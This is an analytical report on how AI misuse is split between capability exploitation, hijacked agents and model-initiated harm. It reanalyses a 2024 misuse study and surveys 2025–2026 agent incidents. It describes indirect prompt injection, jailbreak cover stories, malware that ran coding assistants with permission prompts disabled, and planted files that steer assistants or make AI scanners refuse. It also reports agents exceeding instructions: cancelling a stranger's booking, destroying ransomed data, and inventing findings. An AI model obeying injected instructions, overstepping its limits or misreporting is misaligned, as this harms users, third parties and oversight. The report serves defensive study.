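# Will AI misuse keep relying on what models can do, or shift to hijacked and self-directed agents?

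## Using a model versus attacking it: the distinction and the first count

People misuse AI either by using it to do harm or by attacking the AI system itself. Cloning a company director's voice to commit fraud is an example of the first kind, and corrupting the data a model learns from is an example of the second. Almost all the misuse the press reported in 2023 and early 2024 was of the first kind, and most of it took little skill because the models already did what the wrongdoers wanted.

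Those models produced content that a person then used. An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools, such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes a loop in which software takes the model's output, uses it to run code or call an outside service, and feeds the result back to the model for the next step. NIST noted in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that such systems can run with little or no human oversight. Attackers have more to gain from taking over an agent with access to someone's email and files than from taking over most chatbots, and the agent's mistakes can do damage before anyone has looked at them.

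### Three routes to harm

Once models can act, harm can come about in three ways, which differ in who wanted it.

In capability exploitation, a person deliberately uses a model's ordinary abilities to cause harm, without attacking the system. *Mapping the misuse of generative AI* (Marchal and Xu, 2024) describes a case from February 2024 in which an employee of an international company was persuaded during an online meeting to make a transfer. Every other participant, including the chief financial officer, was a computer-generated fake. The company reportedly lost HK$200 million, about US$26 million. Nobody had to break into an AI system to do this, because the tools are made to produce realistic video and speech.

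In hijacking, an outsider wants the harm and makes an agent serve the outsider's aims without the consent of its principal, the person or organisation it should be working for. The usual method is indirect prompt injection, placing instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page, email or file. Suppose an office worker asks an agent to go through the morning's messages, and one contains an instruction to email everyone the worker is meeting that day a link to some "meeting notes". The agent sends the emails, and the link leads to a page the attacker controls. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports tests that include a task much like this. The attack can work because current agents generally receive the developer's trusted instructions and the outside material as one combined input, with no firm boundary between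 them. NIST likens the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

In model-initiated harm, an agent takes a harmful action that neither its user nor an outsider asked for, so there is no attacker to catch or malicious request to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) documents a small example, in which an agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to a third-party tool. The term covers mistakes like this one as well as cases in which an agent pursues a goal its makers did not intend.

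Jailbreaking is easy to confuse with hijacking, since both use text to get a model to do what it should not. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to ignore its own safeguards. NIST calls this a direct attack, because the attacker is the system's main user and types to the model. Hijacking works through what NIST calls indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker can alter a document or page that the model will take in, and may never use the system. A jailbreaker usually wants help with something that will hurt third parties, whereas a hijacker turns the agent against its own principal, at least at first.

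Both count as system compromise, which is misuse that attacks the AI system itself: its inputs, safeguards, training data, weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or connected components. System compromise is broader than hijacking, since stealing a company's training data compromises a system without redirecting anyone's agent. Some real incidents are hard to classify because a successful jailbreak often produces the same fake voices or malicious code that a person might have got from an unguarded model.

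The three-way split follows distinctions that officials already make. NIST's call for evidence put adversarial attacks, including indirect prompt injection, under one heading and uncompromised models that still threaten security, for instance by pursuing misaligned objectives, under another. It asked respondents to leave out the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, which is capability exploitation. The distinctions matter in practice because a defense against one threat may not work against another. Better refusals may stop some capability exploitation, but they do nothing for someone whose agent has read an email containing malicious instructions. Securing the inbox, in turn, does nothing about an agent that goes wrong on its own.

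In this report, "the mix" means the shares of AI-related harm that come from capability exploitation, hijacking and model-initiated harm. An early attempt to measure part of the mix dates from June 2024.

### How the 2024 study counted

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, set out to learn how people misuse generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio, video or code. The six researchers worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Jigsaw, a Google unit concerned with online threats; and Google.org, the company's charitable arm. Earlier work had relied heavily on foresight exercises and hypothetical scenarios, and existing incident databases sorted cases mainly by the resulting harm. The researchers wanted a list of tactics based on actual cases.

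They drew up a provisional list from the academic and policy literature, then searched for reports. A proprietary "social listening" tool, which gathers material from millions of sources including X, Reddit, blogs and news outlets, identified possible abuses. They also manually searched news sites and blogs from 1 January 2023 to 5 March 2024, combining terms such as "deepfake", "GPT" and "Midjourney" with terms such as "victim", "attack" and "fake". After removing duplicates and cases outside their scope, they had 191 cases.

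Two authors independently read each report and marked the tactics in it, then resolved disagreements by discussion. They revised the list of tactics as new patterns turned up. Where the reporting allowed, they also recorded who was behind the case, who the target was and what the perpetrator wanted. They assigned each case one primary goal, which the authors describe as an "educated guess" from context. A case could involve several tactics, so the study's tables contain more tactics than cases.

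The taxonomy has two halves, one of which contains ten tactics that exploit what models can do. Five of these depict people, and the authors distinguished them by whether the output shows a real person, whether it appears to act in real time, and what someone does with it. Robocalls in President Biden's voice, apparently meant to keep New Hampshire voters at home, are impersonation. Altering photographs to put smiles on detained Indian wrestlers is appropriated likeness. Using many invented accounts to defend the United Arab Emirates' presidency of a climate summit is sockpuppeting. Sexual imagery has its own categories, partly because of the damage it does and partly because platforms generally forbid it whatever its purpose. Three more tactics imitate things other than people, such as documents, events and brands, and the last two concern the volume and aim of content.

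The other half consists of tactics that compromise systems. Some attack the model through its prompts, settings or structure, and others attack its training data. The paper's text mentions eight of these tactics, but its tables list nine. The counts below are sums of the rows in Marchal and colleagues' table of tactics against goals. The last column shows how much of each count came from research or testing.

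| Tactic | What it involves | Counts | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Acting as a real person | 55 | 2 |
| Scaling and amplification | Producing or spreading content in bulk | 34 | 2 |
| Sockpuppeting | Running invented personas | 31 | 2 |
| Falsification | Faking events, documents or other evidence | 29 | 2 |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | Making sexual images of real adults | 22 | 0 |
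| Appropriated likeness | Altering or reusing a real person's image | 20 | 1 |
| Intellectual property infringement | Copying protected work | 11 | 0 |
| Child sexual abuse material | Making sexual images of children | 9 | 0 |
| Targeting and personalisation | Tailoring content to chosen people | 5 | 0 |
| Counterfeit | Passing off an imitation as the real product | 3 | 0 |
| **All exploitation** | | **219** | **9** |
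| Prompt injection | Manipulating a model's text instructions | 11 | 11 |
| Jailbreaking | Getting past a model's restrictions | 4 | 4 |
| Poisoning | Corrupting training data | 4 | 3 |
| Training data exfiltration | Stealing training data | 3 | 3 |
| Adversarial inputs | Tweaking an input to cause errors | 2 | 2 |
| Privacy compromise | Exposing personal details in training data | 2 | 2 |
| Model diversion | Repurposing a model against its makers' intent | 2 | 1 |
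| Steganography | Hiding messages in a model's output | 1 | 1 |
| Model extraction | Stealing a model's design or parameters | 1 | 1 |
| **All compromise** | | **30** | **28** |
| **Total** | | **249** | **37** |

### What the counts show

The paper's main finding was that nearly nine in ten cases exploited model capabilities (219 of 249, or 88%, in its table). However, its percentages appear to be based on counts of tactics, not cases. For example, the paper reports that 27% of cases aimed to shape public opinion, a figure its table gets from 66 divided by 249. A scam that combined three tactics would therefore count three times as much as a scam that used one. This probably does not change the overall picture, but it is a reason not to rely on the second digit of the percentages.

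Impersonation was the most common tactic by a wide margin. Of its 55 counts, 22 were for scams and 20 were for swaying opinion. Across all tactics, the most common goal was manipulating opinion, followed by making money from content (21%) and scams and fraud (18%). Cyberattacks accounted for three of the 249 counts.

Marchal and colleagues attribute the pattern to easy access, since most cases relied on widely available features and needed minimal technical expertise. Many of the schemes were older than generative AI, which made them cheaper and more convincing. Several of the abilities people abuse, such as photorealism, are main selling points that developers are working hard to improve, so a company can't remove them the way it would patch a flaw.

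Of the 30 counts that compromised systems (12% of the total), 28 came from research demonstrations or tests, in which people probed models to expose their weaknesses. A demonstration is not an injury, so the comparison is fairer with research excluded from both halves of the table. That removes 37 counts, nine of them from the exploitation half, and leaves 212. Two of those, a little under 1%, were compromises.

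One of the two was a data-poisoning tool that artists use to make invisible changes to their pictures before putting them online, to spoil any model that trains on them without permission. Some would call that self-defence. The other was FreedomGPT, a chatbot that offered users uncensored output. Neither looks much like the attacks that security researchers worry about, and neither involved an outsider taking over an assistant that was working for somebody else.

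Two is too small a number to give a precise estimate of the share. If the 212 counts were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 0.1% to 3.4%. They are not, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The study is also hard to use as a baseline for hijacking, because its category of prompt injection covers any manipulation of a model's instructions, whoever does it. The paper's example is a user who got ChatGPT to list problematic websites by claiming to want to avoid them. Under NIST's later definitions, that is a direct attack, close to a jailbreak, and no one's agent was hijacked. The 11 prompt injections in the table might include some indirect ones, but the published counts do not separate them. The distinction mattered less in 2023 than it does now, because a typical chatbot then could not send email or delete files.

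A larger count a year later found a similar pattern. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents from two databases, to which people submit cases for manual review. They recorded every failure that contributed to each incident. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, and weakness against adversarial prompting, their nearest category to system compromise, contributed to 19. The two studies used different sources and categories, so their agreement is some evidence that the pattern is real. But both depend on what becomes public, so they could be missing the same kinds of incidents.

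### What the method could not see

For forecasting, two limits of the 2024 study matter more than the rest.

Media reports miss covert attacks. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that journalists favour sensational stories, that companies may keep attacks to themselves, and that jailbreaks and other attacks on models may be happening without publicity. Media-based counts therefore probably understate attacks on models relative to misuse of their capabilities. A fake recording of a politician has to reach the public to work, so it tends to get news coverage. Someone who extracts data through a company's AI system has good reason to hide it, and the company may too.

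Outside research, the study has 210 counts of exploitation and two of compromise. If the press had missed ten compromises for every one it reported, while catching every case of exploitation, compromise would still make up only about 10% of the total. For the two to be equally common, exploitation would have to be about 105 times as likely to be reported as compromise. That seems unlikely for attacks that did serious harm in 2023. It is more plausible for jailbreaks in general, which people can attempt easily and in private, but most of those attempts presumably hurt nobody. The finding that exploitation was more common is therefore fairly reliable for its period, but the 1% figure for compromise is not.

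The other limit comes from the study's definition of misuse, and adjusting for under-reporting can't correct it. The study counted deliberate uses of generative AI that may lead to harm, along with attacks on the systems. It excluded accidents and malfunctions "without a discernible actor involved", such as a model inventing facts or giving biased answers. This is a sensible boundary for a study of misuse, but it means that model-initiated harm could not have appeared in the data, however common it was. Its absence is therefore no evidence that it was rare, whereas the absence of clear hijackings from the real-world cases is weak evidence that hijacking was rare.

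Readers can miss this. *Researchers Develop Taxonomy of Generative AI Misuse From Real World Data*, a summary for Tech Policy Press (Iyer, 2024), explained the nine-in-ten figure as exploitation of capabilities "rather than the harms being generated by the systems themselves". The actual comparison was between exploiting capabilities and attacking systems, and it did not include harms generated by the systems themselves.

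Counts with a wider scope do find unintended harm. Li and colleagues recorded 56 incidents in which a model stated falsehoods as fact, including invented material that ended up in court. They also cite an analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents across AI of all kinds, in which most of the harm was not malicious. The answer therefore depends heavily on which incidents are counted. These figures are still a poor guide to agents, because a lawyer who files a brief with a made-up precedent had a chance to check it and failed to, while an agent that files the brief itself removes that human check.

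Marchal and colleagues called their results a snapshot and warned that misuse might outgrow them as models became "more agentic". Models have since become more agentic. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) described agents as rapidly becoming more powerful and more common, with incidents increasing. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reported wide agreement among respondents to NIST's call for evidence that agents bring new security threats. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) keeps the two older categories of exploited content and attacked systems, and adds a third source of risk, delegating real-world actions to agents, which may be the most consequential.

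The mix of misuse could still shift either way, because agents may also help people who exploit models' capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites research in which agents were often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models were as chatbots. An assistant that can act may help fraudsters and hackers as much as it helps hijackers by giving them a new target. The 2024 count covers a period when models mostly produced text and images, so its findings may not hold once models can act.

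## Agent incidents that do not fit the old categories

The 2024 taxonomy separates using a model's abilities from attacking the system, which worked well enough for fake voices and pictures. With agents, a single incident can involve both. For example, a hacker who lies about their own job to a coding agent gets past a safeguard in order to use hacking skills the agent already has.

Three questions sort most of these cases:

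1. Whose aim does the agent serve when it does the harm: its principal's, an outsider's or nobody's?
2. Did its principal consent?
3. Did anyone break a safeguard or component of the AI system on the way?

An incident's route depends on who wanted the harm and whether the agent's principal consented. It is capability exploitation if the principal wanted the harm, hijacking if an outsider wanted it and the principal did not consent, and model-initiated harm if nobody wanted it. When an outsider wants the harm, the principal usually has not consented, but someone who knowingly lends their agent to a fraudster has, so that case is not hijacking. A broken safeguard or component goes in a note beside the route and does not change it.

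The person typing to an agent is not always its principal. A shop's customer service agent works for the shop, so a customer who talks it into paying an undeserved refund is an outsider hijacking it, even though the customer does it through the chat window.

### The hacker who claims to be a security tester

Companies pay people to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Coding agents are useful for this work, so refusing all of it would hurt defenders. Attackers therefore pretend to have legitimate reasons for their requests. Google (2025) reported that hackers posed as students or researchers to get past its safeguards. The May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a periodic report from Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, described attackers who told a model to act as a security auditor. The group behind a 2025 espionage campaign pretended to work for legitimate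 security firms, according to Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude*.

A jailbroken agent serves the hacker, who is its user and wants the harm, so the case is capability exploitation, with a note that a safeguard was broken. Under the 2024 taxonomy, it would count as compromise, because jailbreaking is listed there as an attack on systems. Security engineers have reason to prefer that grouping, since someone trying to make a model harder to manipulate would want to study jailbreaking and prompt injection together. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, from Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, mentions both as ways to bypass an agent's instructions.

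The older arrangement can distort measurements of the mix, though. Suppose a hundred criminals ask an agent for the same malicious code. If the agent has weak safeguards, it complies, and all hundred cases count as exploitation. If the developer then strengthens the safeguards and half the criminals get round them with a cover story, those 50 cases count as compromises, where before there were none. Attacks on AI systems appear to have risen sharply, even though the criminals want the same thing as before and fewer of them get it.

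It can also be hard to tell whether anyone broke a safeguard. A model that helps someone posing as a security tester may be applying its rules correctly to false information. The same request from a real tester would be legitimate, and an investigator reading the conversation might not be able to tell the two cases apart.

From here on, jailbreaking by the agent's own user counts as capability exploitation, with the broken safeguard noted. "Own user" means someone the agent is supposed to work for, not the customer seeking a refund.

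### Stolen accounts and stolen computing

Companies usually access a commercial model with an API key, a string of characters that lets their software use the model and identifies the account to bill. Anyone who steals the key can use the model at the company's expense. Other thieves break into a company's cloud account and run models on the hardware it rents. Security firms call both practices "LLMjacking", after large language models.

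The September edition of Google's tracker, *From Prompting to Autonomy* (2026), reports that underground prices for compromised AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026, according to a summary by Morris in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. The tracker also describes an April intrusion, which Lojo (2026) recounts in *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk*. The intruder used a leaked access token for GitHub, a site that hosts software code, to get into a victim's cloud, then installed software for running agents and asked the cloud provider to raise the victim's limits on high-performance hardware. Google also suspects a China-linked group of running open-weight models, which anyone can download, inside clouds it has broken into. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*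 (2026), the appeal is that this keeps the group's prompts away from the monitoring on commercial services.

Google and its incident-response firm Mandiant published a separate report on LLMjacking in November, *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that some victims faced fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) adds that some had lost $1 million by the time the access was cut off. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* mentions a smaller user, a software architect who received a surprise bill for $25,000.

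LLMjacking is usually not hijacking in the sense used here, because the thief starts a new agent to work for them instead of turning the account owner's agent against the owner. The owner still loses money and computing power.

The route therefore depends on what the thief does next. If the thief uses the access to attack other companies, the incident counts as capability exploitation, with the stolen key noted. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic points out that stolen access also hides the thief, because the activity appears under the owner's name. This could mislead anyone who counts incidents by which accounts show misuse.

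Some buyers of stolen or otherwise illicit AI access don't plan to use it for harm. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports that some want a bargain and that many are in China, where OpenAI's and Anthropic's services are banned. If a student buys a stolen account and uses it for homework, the account has been stolen but the AI has not been used harmfully, so the case should not be counted as AI misuse.

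The security company CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report distinguishes LLMjacking from a related tactic, "cost harvesting". Business Standard (2026) explains that in cost harvesting, an intruder generates AI activity just to increase the victim's bill. The intruder has no use for the model's output. Cost harvesting is system compromise because it sabotages the victim's AI system, but it fits none of the three routes well.

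Every LLMjacking case is a compromise if an API key counts as a "connected component" of an AI system, but almost none are if compromise means interfering with the model or what it reads. The 2024 table had no row for stolen accounts, so a researcher extending its count to 2026 would have to choose between these definitions. Because the trade in stolen accounts is growing, that choice could affect the result more than how jailbreaks are treated.

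Two kinds of account theft involve hijacking. In the first, a thief logs in to someone's existing assistant and, without any hidden instructions, has it send over the owner's files. The agent is using access that its owner gave it for other purposes. Anthropic describes a case of the second kind, by a Russian-speaking criminal it calls GTG-50020, who had earlier attacked hotel booking platforms. The criminal injected instructions into an AI vendor's automated testing environment and obtained the vendor's keys for several AI providers. The criminal then used those keys to continue attacking the vendor and unrelated targets. A follow-on campaign tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

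Assuming a model in the testing environment followed the injected instructions, the theft of the keys was a hijacking and the later attacks were capability exploitation. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on agents, sensibly has analysts first decide whether the evidence points to one causal process or several distinct attacks, then give each attack one primary class. Under that rule, GTG-50020's campaign gets at least two entries.

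### Malware that gives orders to the victim's assistant

In August 2025 attackers published corrupted versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, on npm, a public library of code packages. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust. When a developer installed one of the packages, a script checked the machine for AI coding assistants, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the assistant with its usual permission requests turned off and prompted it to search the disk for files likely to contain cryptocurrency wallets or other secrets. The malware posted the data it collected to public pages in the victims' GitHub accounts.

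The Nx attack was hijacking because the thieves used the developers' assistants without their consent. It was not indirect prompt injection, because the malware was already running on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions and prompted the assistant as the developer would have. A count that includes only prompt injection as hijacking would miss this attack.

This incident counts as hijacking because, unlike a stolen account, the agent worked with the developer's own files and permissions, on a machine where the developer had installed it to help. It is a poor example of agents giving attackers new access, though, since the malware could have looked for the files itself and the hijacking added little to the access it already had. The assistant was arguably only a search tool, and the malware's makers may just have been exploiting an AI capability, as they would with a model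 of their own.

Newer malware relies more on what the assistant reads. Google's September tracker describes DUSTMAKER, malware that the criminal group TeamPCP spreads through packages that developers download. It hides files in the folders where coding assistants keep project settings, and the files direct the assistants to run malicious commands. Google told The Hacker News that the group's earlier malware, from March and April 2026, lacked this feature (*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). TeamPCP also collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. One infection could therefore lead to a hijacked assistant on the victim's machine and LLMjacking elsewhere.

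Some DUSTMAKER scripts also open with comments about nuclear weapons and biological toxins. Google thinks the aim is to make AI security scanners refuse to process the file, so that they never examine the malicious code underneath. This trick depends on the scanner's safeguard working, so a count of broken safeguards would leave the case out. Yet a tool that was supposed to protect its owner has ended up helping the attacker, without the owner's consent.

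### When a criminal's agent goes too far

An agent may also do more harm than the criminal using it wanted. A possible example is JadePuffer, a campaign that the security company Sysdig reported in July 2026 as the first ransomware attack run by an AI agent. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can charge for the key. According to the software company ManageEngine, JadePuffer's agent encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records with a key that it displayed once and never saved, so the attacker could not have restored the data even if the victim had paid.

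If the criminal wanted a ransom, permanently destroying the data was a mistake that nobody asked for, and so arguably model-initiated harm. Scholes (2026), in *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*, reports a more sceptical reading from a colleague at the security company Expel, who thinks a person was still directing the agent and that the missing key and lack of a bitcoin payment address suggest this person was unskilled. The destruction may also have been deliberate. Later that month, Sysdig reported that JadePuffer had returned to the same target with a program built to destroy AI models and training data. This makes an accident in the first attack somewhat less likely, although the attacker's aims may have changed.

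The same problem arises when no criminal is involved. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant discovered that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the class. There is no sign that the man asked it to remove anyone, so this is model-initiated harm. The classification would be less clear if he had told the assistant to get him in by any means.

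When a criminal's agent goes beyond its instructions, a reasonable default is to record the whole incident as capability exploitation and note the overreach. The extra damage gets a separate entry as model-initiated harm if there is good evidence that the criminal did not want it. Someone who tells an agent to do whatever it takes has accepted much of what it might do, and shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt.

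Investigators often lack the evidence to tell which of an AI's actions a person asked for. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, a November 2026 investigation for the security company Bitdefender, Baciu had to infer an AI's involvement in a ransomware attack largely from the timing of the commands. After a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, no matter how much of the command had changed, while moving to a new task took minutes. That pattern suggests that a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries. But the investigators could not identify the model or rule out that someone was copying and pasting its suggestions, so nobody could say which steps the criminal had asked for.

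### How far the definitions move the count

The ten incidents below are invented. The last column shows whether an analyst would call each one a compromise.

| Incident | Whose aim | Principal consented? | Broken on the way | Route | Compromise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster clones a director's voice | User's | Yes | Nothing | Capability exploitation | No |
| A scammer's agent sends phishing emails | User's | Yes | Nothing | Capability exploitation | No |
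| A hacker posing as a tester gets an agent to attack a bank | User's | Yes | Safeguard | Capability exploitation | If jailbreaks count |
| A user jailbreaks a coding agent to write ransomware | User's | Yes | Safeguard | Capability exploitation | If jailbreaks count |
| A user jailbreaks an image tool to make sexual images of a colleague | User's | Yes | Safeguard | Capability exploitation | If jailbreaks count |
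| A thief runs a scam on a stolen AI account | Thief's | Yes, the thief is the principal | Account security | Capability exploitation | If stolen accounts count |
| An email makes an assistant forward private files | Outsider's | No | Agent's inputs | Hijacking | Yes |
| Malware has a coding assistant look for passwords | Outsider's | No | Installed package | Hijacking | Yes |
| An agent deletes a customer database while tidying up | Nobody's | No | Nothing | Model-initiated harm | No |
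| A blackmailer's agent encrypts files and loses the key | User's | Yes | Nothing | Capability exploitation, overreach noted | No |

Compromise accounts for five of the ten incidents if jailbreaks are included and two if they are not. Including the stolen account adds one to each count, so analysts could report 20%, 30%, 50% or 60% for the same ten incidents. A study limited to deliberate misuse would also exclude the deleted database, which would change every percentage again.

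How jailbreaks are classified makes much less difference to the 2024 study. Moving its four jailbreak counts from compromise to exploitation would lower compromise from 12% of the total to 10%. Moving all 11 prompt injections too, in case they were really jailbreaks, would lower it only to 6%. The classification probably matters more for agents, since hackers now routinely use cover stories, and whole campaigns can count as either exploitation or compromise depending on how jailbreaks are classified.

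Counting jailbreaks as capability exploitation makes that category look more common, which favours the view that misuse will keep relying on what models can do. Noting which cases involved broken safeguards lets readers who prefer the older definition move those cases back to their previous category.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper about tracing agents to the people behind them, classifies harm by whether the agent's operator intended it. An assistant that obeys a malicious email and one that deletes a database by mistake both fall under "unintentional harm", because neither operator wanted the result. This is reasonable for finding the operator, but it puts hijacking and model-initiated harm in the same group.

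*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) classifies 451 records using a list of ten risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. The list has a separate category for hijacked goals, but its "Rogue Agents" category covers both agents that act harmfully outside their authorised scope and agents run by adversaries. The Australian's assistant and a hacker's obedient agent could both fall into that category, so a rise in "rogue" incidents might mean only that more criminals were using agents.

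## Agents working for attackers

Since 2025, spies and criminals have handed more and more of their work to AI agents. Nearly all of this is capability exploitation, like the fraud with the fake finance chief, but the model does more of the job.

### From asking for help to supervising

The simplest way for a hacker to use a model is to ask it for code or an explanation, read the answer and decide what to do with it. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers used AI most often for research and troubleshooting, much as other people do. Some attackers asked models to work out who reports to whom in a large company's finance department, which helps them choose whom to trick.

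A hacker can also delegate steps. They give an agent tools and tell it to do something, such as list the computers on a network they have broken into, then they look at the result and choose the next step. Hackers who delegate more pick the targets and have several agents do most of the rest, sometimes for days, with a lead agent dividing the work among the others. Anthropic found all of these arrangements among the hackers it caught between December 2025 and August 2026. Even those who delegated the most were heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing what the agents had found and making money from it.

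Some malware now uses a model while it runs. Ordinary malware follows instructions written in advance, so it may get stuck when a device does not look as expected. PROMPTSPY, Android malware discovered by the security company ESET, sends Google's Gemini model a description of the phone's screen and performs the taps and swipes that Gemini sends back. Other malware uses a model to rewrite or disguise its code so that antivirus software will not recognise it. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025 that attackers had begun using AI-enabled malware in real operations, though six months later it still described many of these disguises as experimental.

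### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic concluded that the Chinese state backed the group. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), the hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

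The hackers chose the targets and got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing. Their software then split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own and passed them to several copies of Claude. The copies mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

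Anthropic estimated from the pace, number and pattern of requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. At its peak, Claude carried out several operations a second, which no person could do by hand. But these percentages measure effort, and the people's 10–20% mattered more than its size suggests because it included the decisions about whom to attack and how far to go.

Claude often exaggerated its findings and occasionally invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The hackers had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

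Many security researchers were unimpressed. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quoted Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. Others pointed out that the hackers had used well-known tools that defenders can easily detect, and that most of the attacks had failed. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* also reported doubts about how autonomous the operation was.

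Anthropic had also not published any indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as internet addresses and file fingerprints) that other organisations can use to check whether the same attacker has reached them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported complaints about this and an accusation from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that Anthropic was scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

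The lack of indicators was a serious problem because only Anthropic had the logs, so nobody outside the company could check the 80–90% figure. Anthropic has since published indicators for many of its 2026 cases. The doubts about what models can do now look weaker, because Google has described similar and more autonomous attacks from its own evidence.

Even with a low success rate, an agent can benefit attackers if it is much cheaper than a skilled hacker. Suppose a criminal gang spends $1,000 on labour for each target, succeeds once in 50 tries and makes $20,000 from each success. It earns an average of $400 per target, so it loses $600. If agents cut the labour cost to $100, the gang makes an average profit of $100 per target even if only one try in 100 succeeds.

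### Under six hours, then no operator

In the second quarter of 2026, a thief, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud account and used it to steal thousands of passwords and digital keys. According to SiliconANGLE, the thief built an attack system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents, with prepared playbooks that guided the scanning and theft. The system fixed its own technical problems and switched internet addresses without an operator. Its traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses.

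The thief planned, built and ran the operation in less than six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. That probably doesn't include all the work, since the thief had already broken into the cloud account and somebody had written the playbooks in advance, but it is still very fast for a theft on this scale.

Anthropic found the espionage campaign by watching its own customers' accounts, whereas CyberInsider notes that Google's findings draw partly on Mandiant's incident investigations. Mandiant can see what happened on the victim's side, including in attacks that used other companies' models.

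In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's report *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* described an attack that needed even less from people. The hackers used an AI system known as "exploit_agent", according to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that the system wrote and launched its own exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) with no human involvement. In the 2025 espionage campaign, a person had still approved each move to a break-in.

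The attack exploited flaws that already had patches, so organisations that had installed the patches should have been safe from those exploits. It also left plenty of traces for investigators. Trading stealth for speed probably suits a criminal who wants many victims quickly better than a spy who hopes to stay hidden for months.

The espionage group had to develop its own framework in 2025, but hackers can now get much of the same thing for free. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advises defenders on intruders who use ARTEX and similar agent software made for security testing. Anthropic found several hackers using PentAGI, another such program that anyone can download.

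AI is also helping criminals find flaws that have no patch. In May 2026, Google reported the first "zero-day" exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. This one bypassed the second login check on a popular tool for managing computer systems, although an attacker still needed a valid password. Google was confident that a model had helped because the code contained tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google warned the maker and may have stopped them.

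John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". In a review of 2025, Google said it did not consider that year's breaches the direct result of AI, because the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures. Both statements can be true, since an agent may find a weak password sooner than a person would but still needs the password to be weak.

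### What 832 banned accounts show

Famous cases are weak evidence of how hackers usually use AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The study included only those with enough detail to identify the techniques involved, so the 832 are not a complete or random sample of the accounts Anthropic banned. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods.

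Most of the 832 hackers used Claude to prepare, with 560 (67.3%) using it to develop malware and only 54 (6.5%) using it for "lateral movement", which means getting from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Four in five misused the agent Claude Code, but many evidently used it to write programs and broke in some other way, if they tried to at all.

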